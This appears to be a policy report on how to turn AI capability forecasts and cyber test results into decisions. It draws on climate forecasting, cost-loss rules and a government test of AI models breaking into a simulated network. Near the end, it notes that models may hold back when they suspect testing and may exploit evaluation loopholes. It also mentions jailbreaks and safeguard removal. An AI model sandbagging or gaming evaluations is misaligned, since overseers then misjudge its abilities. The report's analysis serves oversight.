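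This is the only experiment here, so it is the best evidence on cause and effect, but it asked the public about job losses rather than officials about dangerous capabilities. A minister who hears that AI will soon be able to break into hospital networks has powers and duties that a survey respondent lacks. The experiment may also have missed effects as small as two or three percentage points, because each of its four groups had only about 610 people if they were equal in size.

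Officials' views can change quickly, though perhaps not because of forecasts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and being able to try it may have persuaded officials more than any forecast date would have, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Of the officials surveyed, 52% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, so many would probably welcome better information.

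### Where AI differs from the weather

Seasonal forecasters can check their methods against decades of rainfall records, but no comparable record exists for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Short-range forecasts of test scores can be checked, but Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on those does not guarantee accuracy on vaguer questions about the distant future. A short record is also weak evidence of skill. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 38% chance of getting at least six out of ten right, but only a 3% chance of getting at least 60 out of 100.

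Time alone may not solve this, because AI systems change while the record accumulates. Californian farmers wanted to watch a new seasonal forecast for five years. Over that period, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 180-fold, even at the slower of the AI Security Institute's two estimated rates. Unlike measures of rainfall, tests of AI also become less informative as models improve. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, and many leading models have since scored so similarly that the test barely separates them.

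The economic case for seasonal forecasts also relies on someone making the same decision every year. A minister deciding how to prepare for the first AI system that can help a novice build a biological weapon gets one attempt. A skilful forecast still improves the odds, but the minister has no later attempts in which to average out bad luck or apply what they learned. The comparison with seasonal forecasting works much better for AI decisions that recur, such as which software to patch this month or whether to release the latest model.

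Climate forecasting can also be subject to conflicts of interest. In Ceará, politicians used the state forecasting agency for electoral advantage. But climate forecasters don't sell what they forecast, whereas AI companies build the systems, run many of the tests and profit from sales. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day the company announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard, and that version differed substantially from the one it released. The bias could run either way, since a company may exaggerate what its model can do to attract investors or play down the dangers to avoid regulation. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasters should be independent of the organisations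 whose futures they predict.

Unlike a drought, hackers can change course in response to a forecast. Suppose a government agency warns that AI will soon find serious flaws in one brand of hospital software. Hospitals rush to patch it, and attackers switch to another brand or strike before the patches are in place. IFP notes that statistical models do badly at predicting an adversary who reacts to the predictions. Publishing a detailed warning could also show attackers where to look, a risk that doesn't arise with rainfall forecasts.

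Finally, decisions about AI can change the hazard itself as well as the damage it causes, whereas a farmer who plants a hardier crop reduces only the damage from a drought. If a company delays a model after a warning, the dangerous capability may arrive later than forecast, and the warning may look like a mistake. Forecasts can also speed up the events they predict. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips, then became a target that firms planned their research around because they feared falling behind. A forecast of AI capabilities is therefore hard to interpret unless it states what its producer assumes companies and governments will do.

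### Which lessons survive

The climate findings about organisations transfer better than those that depend on the nature of weather.

| Lesson from climate forecasting | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast must arrive in time for the decision | Yes, with more urgency | Replacing a hospital's systems can take longer than several doublings in AI capability |
| People avoid new methods that expose them to blame | Yes | An interviewee described similar fears in US intelligence (Samotin and colleagues) |
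| Delivering a forecast is not enough | Yes | No office took responsibility for putting the US market's forecasts into reports (Samotin and colleagues) |
| Some users cannot act, however good the forecast | Yes | Many organisations still run software that its makers no longer support |
| Long contact with producers builds trust | Partly | Contact with a company that sells the model may build trust it has not earned |
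| Wider distribution helps more people prepare | Partly | Attackers can use detailed warnings too |
| A small amount of skill pays off over time | Only for repeated decisions | Preparing for a capability's first appearance happens once |
| Users can wait for a long record or official approval | No | The US Army Corps of Engineers took 10 to 15 years to make an innovation standard practice |
| Acting on a forecast does not change the hazard | No | Companies and governments can delay or speed up a capability |

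Some of the climate lessons that apply to AI have stronger evidence than others. Interviews in both fields support the lessons about blame and unclear responsibility. The claim that timing and inability to act matter for AI is based mainly on how long defences take to install, because researchers have not yet asked hospital managers or regulators which AI forecasts they ignored and why.

### The case that accuracy matters more

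Some people would object that AI forecasts are not yet good enough to justify making them more usable. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* reports that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the research on superforecasters, said at a Harvard event that people often have "very limited predictive ability" and great confidence in explanations they construct afterwards. If that is true of people who forecast AI, presenting their forecasts more clearly and working more closely with users could make a bad forecast more influential.

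The record of the best human forecasters is also less impressive than its reputation. Ciocca and colleagues repeat a popular claim that amateurs in one tournament beat the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market by 25–30%. IFP traced a similar claim to an unpublished study that used a more effective method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' advantage fell to about 10% and was not statistically significant. One of the IFP article's two writers co-leads a forecasting group, so this doubt runs against his own interest. Analysts may have lost little by ignoring the amateurs, but this doesn't explain why they ignored their own market, which was more accurate than their traditional reports.

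For AI, the objection is strongest against forecasts of distant dates. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of specific timeline predictions as low, but that of trends in computing power and the general shift towards earlier dates as high. The Forecasting Research Institute's groups differed by up to nine years on the same software milestone, and presenting their forecasts better would not show a minister which date to budget for. Scores on short-run forecasts may not show whose long-run dates are more reliable either. In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organiser of a yearly AI forecasting survey noted that people who expected advanced AI before 2030 had scored about the same as those who expected it later.

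Inaccuracy is a less convincing explanation for inaction when the information concerns the present. Many organisations fail to install available patches for old software flaws, though they need no forecast to know that attackers exploit such flaws. One way to tell whether accuracy is the main problem is to ask what a decision-maker would do with a perfect forecast. A minister who would fund new defences only if she knew that a capability would arrive by 2028 needs a more accurate forecast. A hospital manager who has no money to replace vulnerable software and no authority to disconnect it needs money or authority, even if he knows exactly when an attack will come.

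## Start from the decision and the probability that would change it

Asking what someone would do with a perfect forecast also helps show which forecast they need. A minister who would fund hospital defences whatever the forecast does not need one for that decision. If she would fund them only above a certain probability, forecasters should know that threshold, because their work matters most when their estimate is close to it.

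### Write the forecast question last

Under the loading-dock model, forecasters choose the question first and look for users afterwards. Starting from the decision reverses the order:

1. Name the person or organisation with the authority to act.
2. List their options, including doing nothing and waiting.
3. Find the latest date on which they can choose and still finish the work in time.
4. Estimate the cost of acting.
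5. Estimate the loss if the harm occurs, and how much of it the action would prevent.
6. Write a forecast question whose answer could change the choice.

A hypothetical health ministry is deciding whether to harden its hospital networks by separating medical equipment from office computers and installing offline backups. The work would cost £20 million and take nine months, and the ministry must commit the money by 31 March 2027. A major attack in 2028 would cost £200 million, and hardening would prevent half of that loss. The ministry therefore needs to know, by March, the probability that a major attack will shut down its hospital networks in 2028.

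The question "When will AI be able to hack a hospital?" is about capability, but the ministry needs a forecast of harm. Suppose forecasters see a 60% chance that AI will have the capability by 2028, and a 50% chance of a major attack if it does. The probability of a major attack is then 30%, assuming that no such attack could happen without the capability.

The deadline limits which options belong on the list. Before Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans in 2005, most people had less than 48 hours to decide what to do, according to the National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006). They could evacuate homes and oil platforms, and regional railways used the forecast of the storm's path to move trains out of the city. Even a perfect forecast would have come too late to rebuild a levee.

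### The cost-loss rule

The ministry can now work out its decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than waiting. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss from an attack, e the fraction of that loss that acting prevents, and p the probability of an attack. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs C and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper on average when

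C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL)

For the ministry, C/(eL) is 20 divided by 0.5 × 200, or 20%.

| Forecast probability of an attack | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of hardening | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £20 million | £30 million | Do nothing |
| 20% | £40 million | £40 million | No difference |
| 30% | £60 million | £50 million | Harden |

Revising the forecast from 18% to 22% would reverse the ministry's choice, but a revision from 30% to 40% would not change it. The US intelligence professional who thought the difference between 20% and 40% rarely matters would be right whenever the threshold lies outside that range. Forecasters can't know whether it does until they ask about costs and losses.

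Another agency can reach the opposite decision from the same forecast. Suppose an ambulance service could spend £3 million on a backup dispatch system that would prevent 75% of an £80 million loss from a major attack. The system would save £60 million if the attack happened, so it is worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 5% (3 divided by 60). At a forecast of 10%, the ambulance service should buy the system, while the ministry should do nothing. An official who simplified the forecast to "a major attack is unlikely" would mislead the ambulance service.

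What forecasters themselves stand to lose can affect the warnings they issue. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* works out the best warning colour at each of eight forecast levels, first for a typical user and then for the forecaster. Red is best for the user at the top three levels but never best for the forecaster, because false alarms harm forecasters more and the highest levels are hard to predict. Users who receive only the colour are therefore relying on the forecaster's tolerance for false alarms.

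### When to wait for the next update

Suppose the ministry receives its 30% forecast in December and expects an update in March, just before its deadline. The update has a 40% chance of raising the probability to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. The average of the two possible updates, weighted by their chances, is 30%, as it should be if the December forecast is sound.

If the ministry acts in December, it spends £20 million to prevent an expected loss of £30 million, for a net gain of £10 million. If it waits, there is a 40% chance that it will spend £20 million to prevent an expected loss of £60 million, and a 60% chance that it will spend nothing. The expected net gain from waiting is 40% of £40 million, or £16 million. Waiting is better by £6 million, even though 30% is above the ministry's threshold.

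Waiting can also make the action less effective. If the update arrived in June, the work would finish three months into 2028 and prevent less of the loss. With the same possible forecasts, waiting would be worthwhile only if the late work prevented more than 37.5% of the loss, compared with 50% for on-time work. If every plausible update were above 20%, the ministry would gain nothing by waiting because it would harden the networks anyway.

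AI forecasts can change a lot from one update to the next. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. One of its milestones is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Within three months, one forecaster's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague's moved by a similar amount. A minister who waited for that update would have learned that she had over a year less to prepare than she had thought.

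### Five kinds of forecast user

The cost-loss rule assumes that users know their costs and losses. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, found that few users work this way. He reviewed five uses of probabilistic forecasts, in whaling, weather, HIV, world population and university admissions, and identified five types of user. The AI examples in the table are invented.

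| Type of user | What they need | Raftery's example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes user | A single best estimate | Someone choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt | A manager choosing a topic for staff training |
| General assessor | An overall idea of how uncertain the forecast is | Readers of the UN's annual report on HIV | An adviser deciding how seriously to take a survey of AI timelines |
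| Change assessor | The range of results to expect if nothing unusual is happening | Health officials who see HIV prevalence rise | A regulator who sees a model's hacking score jump |
| Risk avoider | The probability of a bad outcome, to compare with a limit | The commission that sets whaling quotas | A regulator who blocks a release if the risk of serious misuse is above a limit |
| Decision theorist | Full probabilities, to combine with known losses | A wind energy company bidding for a supply contract | A bank comparing the cost of a patch with expected fraud |

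Different types of decision-makers need different parts of the same forecast. Suppose forecasters give a median date of 2030 for a dangerous capability and a 10% chance that it will arrive by 2028. A general assessor needs to know how far apart those dates are, while a risk avoider may care only about 2028.

None of the five cases involved a decision theorist. Raftery suggests that people often do not know how they value different losses, and that working this out and then doing the calculation takes a lot of effort. The wind company is an exception because its contract sets the penalty for supplying too little electricity, so all its gains and losses are in money. Forecasts had some success in all these cases, so the cases can't show how common each type is. But they suggest that forecasters should expect to help most officials find their threshold.

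Officials may be unable to quantify the harm of preparing too little but still judge it to be about three times as bad as preparing too much, and that rough ratio may be enough. If it holds for errors of any size, they should plan for the 75th percentile of the forecast (3/(3+1) = 0.75), the level that actual need has a 25% chance of exceeding.

### Forecasts for users whose circumstances differ

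A forecaster who serves millions of people cannot calculate a threshold for each of them. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the local start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Crops can fail if farmers plant after the first rain and a dry spell follows. The forecasters could estimate the chance of such a dry spell, but did not know which farmers had irrigation, drought-tolerant seed or a second income.

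The programme's framework, set out in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026), therefore gives farmers probabilities and leaves the choice to them. If there is a 30% chance that early rain is a false start to the monsoon, a family that depends entirely on its crop may wait, while a farmer with a secure job elsewhere may plant. Simply telling everyone not to expect the true start within two weeks would not meet both farmers' needs.

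Aitken and colleagues prove that no farmer does worse on average with well-calibrated probabilities than with a yes-or-no version of them. A farmer who is told the probability is 30% can convert it into a yes or no at whatever threshold suits them, but can't recover the 30% from a "no". The proof assumes that farmers understand the probabilities, so the team used focus groups to help design the messages. Probabilities may also make advice more persuasive. Raftery describes an experiment in which people followed advice based on the best decision only if they also received the probabilities behind it.

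The framework also requires a forecast to improve on what users already know. In one region, past records give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who reaches 26 June without steady rain can rule out all the earlier dates, which leaves only about 21% of the historical probability. The chance that the monsoon will start that week is then roughly 42% (9 divided by 21). A forecaster who used 9% as the baseline would take credit for information that farmers could get by looking at their fields.

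Beyond one week ahead, AI weather models did not beat this stricter baseline on their own, so the team sent out forecasts that combined two of them with the historical probabilities. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combination had about 15% less error than the baseline one week ahead. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted for four weeks. Weekly updates let farmers with flexible plans wait for a better forecast, while those who had to order seed early could use the first one.

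Some of the framework's assumptions may not hold for AI. It assumes that each farmer's choice affects only that farmer, but when one hospital hardens its network, attackers may move to another. It also requires calibrated probabilities, and few long-range AI forecasts have reached their dates, so their calibration is mostly untested. The 42% depends on the monsoon arriving every year, so each dry week makes it more likely to start in the next. A year without a forecast AI capability could instead mean that the capability is much further away than forecasters thought.

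### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast describes what will happen if someone takes a particular action, or does not. Comparing forecasts for the two cases shows what difference the decision would make, which the RAND review found missing from ordinary forecasts. The cost-loss rule already uses this comparison, because e depends on the loss with and without the action.

Raftery produced conditional forecasts for his own university statistics department, which had to decide how many funded places to offer new graduate students before it knew how many would accept. If too few accepted, it lost teaching posts to other departments, and if too many did, it had to look for more money. These problems were equally likely with 20 offers, but with 23 the chance of losing posts was only one in three. The head of department chose 23, and the department funded everyone who accepted. In retrospect,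 the choice implied that losing a post was about twice as bad as finding money for another student, although nobody in the department had ever discussed that ratio.

Forecasters have begun to do the same for AI policy. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

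The estimate is much shorter than six weeks partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. The group expected a longer delay from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. It estimated that if the wait continued while AI increasingly automates AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That estimate used the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm the group's estimates.

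Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" compared with the gap between leading US companies, which is rarely more than a few months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks could be a large part of a company's lead and still hardly affect when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The estimate does not show whether the delay was a good decision, either. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to run it. To judge the decision, Anthropic would need forecasts of the chance of theft or dangerous behaviour with and without the extra six weeks. The two or three days are the relevant figure for a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its records system, but they are too few to change any plans.

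Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the two futures happens. Nobody will see the future in which Anthropic started in November, so readers have to judge the estimate by the model that produced it and by its producers' interests. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and a finding that a milder measure achieves little supports that position. However, the project called the effect of the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

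### Where the cost-loss rule is weakest

Often nobody knows how large the loss would be. If a hospital attack could cost between £100 million and £1 billion, the ministry's threshold could be anywhere from 40% down to 4%. The rule still gives a clear answer for a forecast of 50% or 2%, because both fall outside that range. For a forecast of 15%, the ministry would gain more from studying the likely damage than from improving the forecast.

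When the potential loss is catastrophic, the threshold for acting falls towards zero. Some transport agencies treat their roads if there is any chance of rain or snow, according to the National Research Council. That may be sensible when treating a road costs far less than a serious accident, but protecting against an AI catastrophe could be very expensive, and officials cannot pay to protect against every improbable disaster.

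A decision can depend on the difference between probabilities that nobody can check. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion a year to prevent 10% of the losses from a human-caused epidemic that would cost £1 trillion. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of an epidemic is above 1% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert estimates are 0.3% a year, and 1.5% if AI models achieve certain test results, so the government should spend the money only at the higher estimate. No track record could show which estimate is closer, since they imply one epidemic every 333 years or every 67. The test results are much easier to check, so the government should first find out whether models have already achieved them.

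The rule also minimises average cost, which is not always what people want. A farmer may reasonably buy drought-tolerant seed that produces a smaller harvest in most years because a single crop failure would ruin the family. Aitken and colleagues show that a forecast can make such a farmer better off while reducing expected income. A hospital that could not survive one major attack should likewise act at a lower probability than the formula's threshold.

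Decision-makers who can't agree on how to weigh a loss against a benefit may still agree on how much risk to accept. The International Whaling Commission had to set a quota for Inuit hunters that would let a depleted population of bowhead whales recover. Raftery reports that its scientists did not think its members could agree on how to weigh a whale's death against the benefit to an Inuit community. The members could agree that the hunt should have no more than a 5% chance of causing the population to fall. Statisticians estimated how many whales the hunters could take without a decline, and the commission used the 5th percentile of that estimate as the upper limit for the quota. Over the next ten years, the hunt continued and the whale population grew substantially.

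AI regulators could set a similar limit on the probability of serious harm from a release. They would still have to choose the percentage, and a 5% limit suitable for a gradual fall in whale numbers would be dangerously high for an epidemic. The whaling scientists also had a population model with births, deaths and catches, but nothing comparable exists for estimating the probability that people will misuse a new AI system.

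Irreversible choices need a different threshold. A council that closes a school may have to find another building if pupil numbers recover, so Raftery suggests basing the decision on a high estimate of future enrolment, such as the 90th percentile, instead of the median. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A company can still change its mind after postponing a model. Amodei said Anthropic could extend its delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

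The £6 million the ministry gains by waiting is one way to price this difference. An irreversible action should produce enough expected benefit to make up for losing the chance to use the next forecast. The same reasoning favours acting early when the harm is irreversible and the precaution is temporary.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

Planners who do not trust any of the probabilities can look for an option that works tolerably well in every plausible future. The RAND review's advice to prepare for several scenarios is based on this approach. One version is to compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs.

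Suppose the health ministry can also replace its old systems entirely, which would cost £150 million and prevent 90% of the loss from an attack. The table gives the total cost of each option, including any losses from an attack, in millions of pounds.

| Option | No attack | £200 million attack | £600 million attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 600 | 390 |
| Harden | 20 | 120 | 320 | 110 |
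| Replace | 150 | 170 | 210 | 150 |

Hardening has the smallest maximum regret. It costs £20 million more than necessary if no attack happens and £110 million more than necessary if the worst attack happens. The ministry can conclude this without settling whether the probability is 10% or 30%, which is useful when forecasters disagree by years.

Some AI policy proposals follow a similar logic, in that governments could adopt them without agreeing on when AI will automate research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes diplomacy to keep open the option of international cooperation on the risks of automated AI research. IFP proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research now, and shifting resources away from that research only if developers exceed a threshold.

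However, this approach can cost more than it saves. If the true chance of a £200 million attack is 5% and no larger attack is possible, hardening costs £20 million to prevent an expected loss of £5 million. A government that did this for every plausible threat would run out of money and would then need probabilities to decide which threats to drop.

The result also depends on which scenarios planners include. If they add a £1 billion attack to the table, the largest regret from hardening rises to £270 million and replacement becomes the best option, even if the chance of that attack is one in a thousand. Leaving out a scenario can be just as misleading. Until 1991 the whaling commission's scientists set a safe catch by running their model with high, central and low values for birth and death rates. They abandoned the method because the resulting range had no probability attached and could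 make a decision look safer than it was.

Planners can reduce this problem by working out how likely the extra scenario would have to be to change the choice. If the only possibilities are a £1 billion attack and no attack, replacing the systems is cheaper on average than hardening them when the probability of the attack is above 32.5%. The ministry then only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below roughly one in three.

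## Turn test results into consequences people can act on

The health ministry needs to know how likely an attack is to shut down its hospitals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can tell it what a model did to a simulated company network. Estimating the risk to hospitals from that result takes evidence about attackers, defences and patients that the testers do not have. Weather forecasters have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade, because a hospital cannot tell from a wind speed whether it will lose power.

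### From the weather to its effects

An impact-based forecast describes an event and its consequences for people and services. If a forecast gives only a wind speed of 70 miles an hour, the manager of a care home has to work out how the wind will affect the home. She has a reason to test the generator if the forecast also includes that falling trees will probably cut the power and that repairs could take two days.

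The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, issued guidelines on forecasting the effects of weather in 2015. It argued that people need to know "what the weather might DO" as well as what it will be. It believed accurate and timely warnings had fallen short because emergency managers and the public didn't understand the likely effects. In WMO's *Impact-based forecasting informs anticipatory action*, a WMO director says better warnings have reduced deaths, but that deaths remain "unnecessarily high" for the same reason.

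Forecasting effects requires information about exposure (who and what is in the way) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). A gale that would harm nobody on an empty moor could kill people at a campsite. Weather services often have little of this information, so the guidelines urge them to work closely with agencies that have it.

Test results are hard to summarise clearly. *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, 2023) explains that the UK Met Office combines likelihood and severity in its yellow, amber and red warnings, but does not give the public the probabilities behind them. Someone who sees only the colour cannot tell whether it means a probable minor disruption or a less likely disaster.

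### Whether impact-based warnings change behaviour

The evidence that describing impacts makes people act is weak. *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions* reports a 2015 survey in which half the participants read a warning about an imaginary storm's impacts and half read one about its wind speed. The impact-based warning seemed to make people feel more threatened and understand the effects better, but it did not make them more ready to take protective action.

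Some earlier surveys had found that people respond more to impact-based warnings than to standard ones. But people answering a survey about an imaginary storm aren't in danger, so they may think more slowly and analytically than they would in a real one. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment that avoided this problem by testing warnings before real weather, with people randomly assigned to receive either impact-based or standard ones. The impact-based warnings changed behaviour no more than the standard ones. People did respond more when the warning came closer to the event, which suggests that they were acting out of fear of an imminent threat.

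These results are a good reason not to expect a minister to act just because a warning mentions hospitals. But they may understate the value of describing impacts to officials. Most people already know roughly what a gale does, but few ministers know what it means for a model to "solve a cyber range", so they have more to learn from an explanation. Ministries also decide on budgets over months, which is more like answering a survey than reacting to an approaching storm. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on officials who receive AI warnings.

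The finding about timing is a problem for warnings about AI, because hospital defences take months to build and people are not frightened by a threat that far away. It might help to lead with the date by which work must start, which is always earlier than the attack. That is also untested, and in the American survey about job losses, nearer dates made little difference to people's views.

### The chain from a test result to harm

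The AI equivalent of an impact-based forecast has to connect a test result to harm through several links. Each link depends on the ones before it, and different organisations hold the evidence for them.

| Link | What the decision-maker needs to know | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From test result to real capability | Would the model do as well against real systems, and could it do better? | Tests on real software, on varied networks and against active defenders | AI companies, government testers, private testers |
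| From capability to access | Who can use the model at full strength? | Tests of safeguards, records of vetted users, security against theft, the lag of downloadable models | Mostly AI companies; outside testers for downloadable models |
| From access to use | Which attackers would use it, and against whom? | Intelligence on criminals and hostile states, signs of misuse on accounts, investigations of past attacks | Intelligence agencies, AI companies, security firms |
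| From use to a successful attack | Would the target's defences stop or detect it? | Lists of exposed systems, patching times, results of security exercises | Each hospital, bank or utility |
| From a successful attack to harm | What would stop working, for how long, and who would suffer? | Records of past outages, tests of backups, numbers of patients affected | Service managers, ministries |

No single organisation holds all of this information, and some have reasons to keep their part secret. A hospital will not want to publish a list of its weakest systems, and an intelligence agency will not want to reveal how it watches criminals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as the second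 most important priority in AI security. It also listed frameworks for connecting AI capabilities to their effects on society, but did not rank them in the top ten for importance.

### The December 2026 network test, link by link

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. The network represents the computers of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's staff expected the network to resist AI models for much longer than it did.

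The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares the result with one from April, when a model first completed an easier simulation called The Last Ones. The institute had reported that this model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the simulation in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
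| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, following many standard defensive practices |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Active security team | No | No |
| Best model's record | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |

The success rate rose even though the network became harder, so the progress is larger than either change alone would suggest. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is.

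The cost also fell quickly. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, took a median of $429 and 42.6 hours per success. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about 11 weeks later, took $168 and 15.4 hours. The widely quoted figures of $50 and 5 hours 18 minutes come from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. At the median of $168, 200 successful runs would cost about $34,000, so that price would not deter an organised criminal group that could get an unrestricted version of the model.

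The result is strong evidence that the models can move through a well-built network on their own. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. It is less clear whether they could have got in from outside, because the setup error gave them access to internal systems. Although they had no login details, they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The next version of the test will measure breaking in and moving around inside separately.

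The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. Irregular's tests with real software and hardware suggest steadier progress. Astra's success rate was more than four times Sol's on easy challenges, but only about twice Sol's on medium and hard ones. Testing on a single network makes progress look more sudden than it is, because a model scores almost nothing until it can manage the hardest step.

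**Access.** AISI tested the model without the safeguards that the public faces. OpenAI reports that in its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates don't convert directly into a chance of misuse, because an attack takes many requests. Refusing most of them might stop the attack, but one jailbreak that worked on every request would defeat the safeguard.

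Downloadable models will matter more for most defenders, since users can remove the models' safeguards. According to KBY Technologies, reporting by the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that these models trail the best ones by four to six months. If that lag holds, they will match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and March 2027. AISI cautions that its lag estimate does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the latest jumps in ability. The NCSC says only that comparable capability will probably reach downloadable models during 2027.

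**Use by attackers.** The test does not show who would attack or why. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it highly likely that AI will let attackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but unlikely that it will change their goals. Criminals who already extort money from hospitals would presumably continue. They also have ways around company controls. Martin reports that some of the AI-assisted attacks since September relied on illegal resellers of access to AI models.

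**Defences.** On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the agency said the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if someone responds in time.

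Real systems can also be easier to attack than the simulation. Martin reported that during security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

**Harm.** The fictional research company in the test has no patients, so the test provides no evidence about this link. A hospital has to work out for itself which wards would lose their records and how long staff could manage on paper.

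### What to write for three different readers

The same test supports different messages, because each reader controls a different link. A minister deciding whether to pay for hospital defences might receive this:

> AI models can now break through a well-secured simulated company network without human help for under $200. In April the best model could only get through a small, weakly secured one, and it failed in most attempts. Nobody was defending the network in the test, and the public version of the model has safeguards, so this does not mean that every hospital is about to be attacked. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to reach this level during 2027. Hardening hospital networks takes nine months, so work that starts now would finish in September.

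The hospital's security chief needs less about the model and more about what to do on Monday:

> Assume that during 2027 attackers will be able to find routes through our network that we do not know about. Disconnect everything that does not need the internet, starting with systems we cannot patch or monitor, and patch the rest within hours. Our records system will take 18 months to replace, so isolate it as far as patient care allows. In the test, nobody was watching for the model's attacks, so make sure that someone is watching our network at night and has the authority to disconnect a system. Check that the wards can work from offline backups.

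A regulator who oversees AI companies needs to know what the result establishes about the product:

GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened network in all 12 runs with its cyber safeguards off. This supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model. One criterion for that rating is carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The result does not show whether the safeguards work, so decision-makers need independent tests of them. They also need to know who can use the less restricted version and how OpenAI protects the model from theft. AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models on this network, so we can't assume that theirs are less capable.

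None of the three messages gives the probability of an attack on hospitals, because it cannot be derived from the test. The minister still needs that probability to compare the cost of hardening with the expected loss.

### When a test understates ability or overstates danger

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't try hard enough to draw out what it can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's February estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing came from tests that limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, AISI gave leading models up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy may also understate its ability, since AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

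A model may also hold back if it suspects it is being tested, and a bigger budget would not solve that problem. For both reasons, a success is usually more informative than a failure. A success shows that the model can get through the network under those conditions, but a failure could mean that it lacked the ability, ran out of time or held back. AISI accordingly describes its December results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

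Successes can mislead too. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model may pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Artificial test conditions can also exaggerate the danger. AISI's simulations have lacked penalties for setting off alerts, so an attack that a real security team would have stopped could still count as a success.

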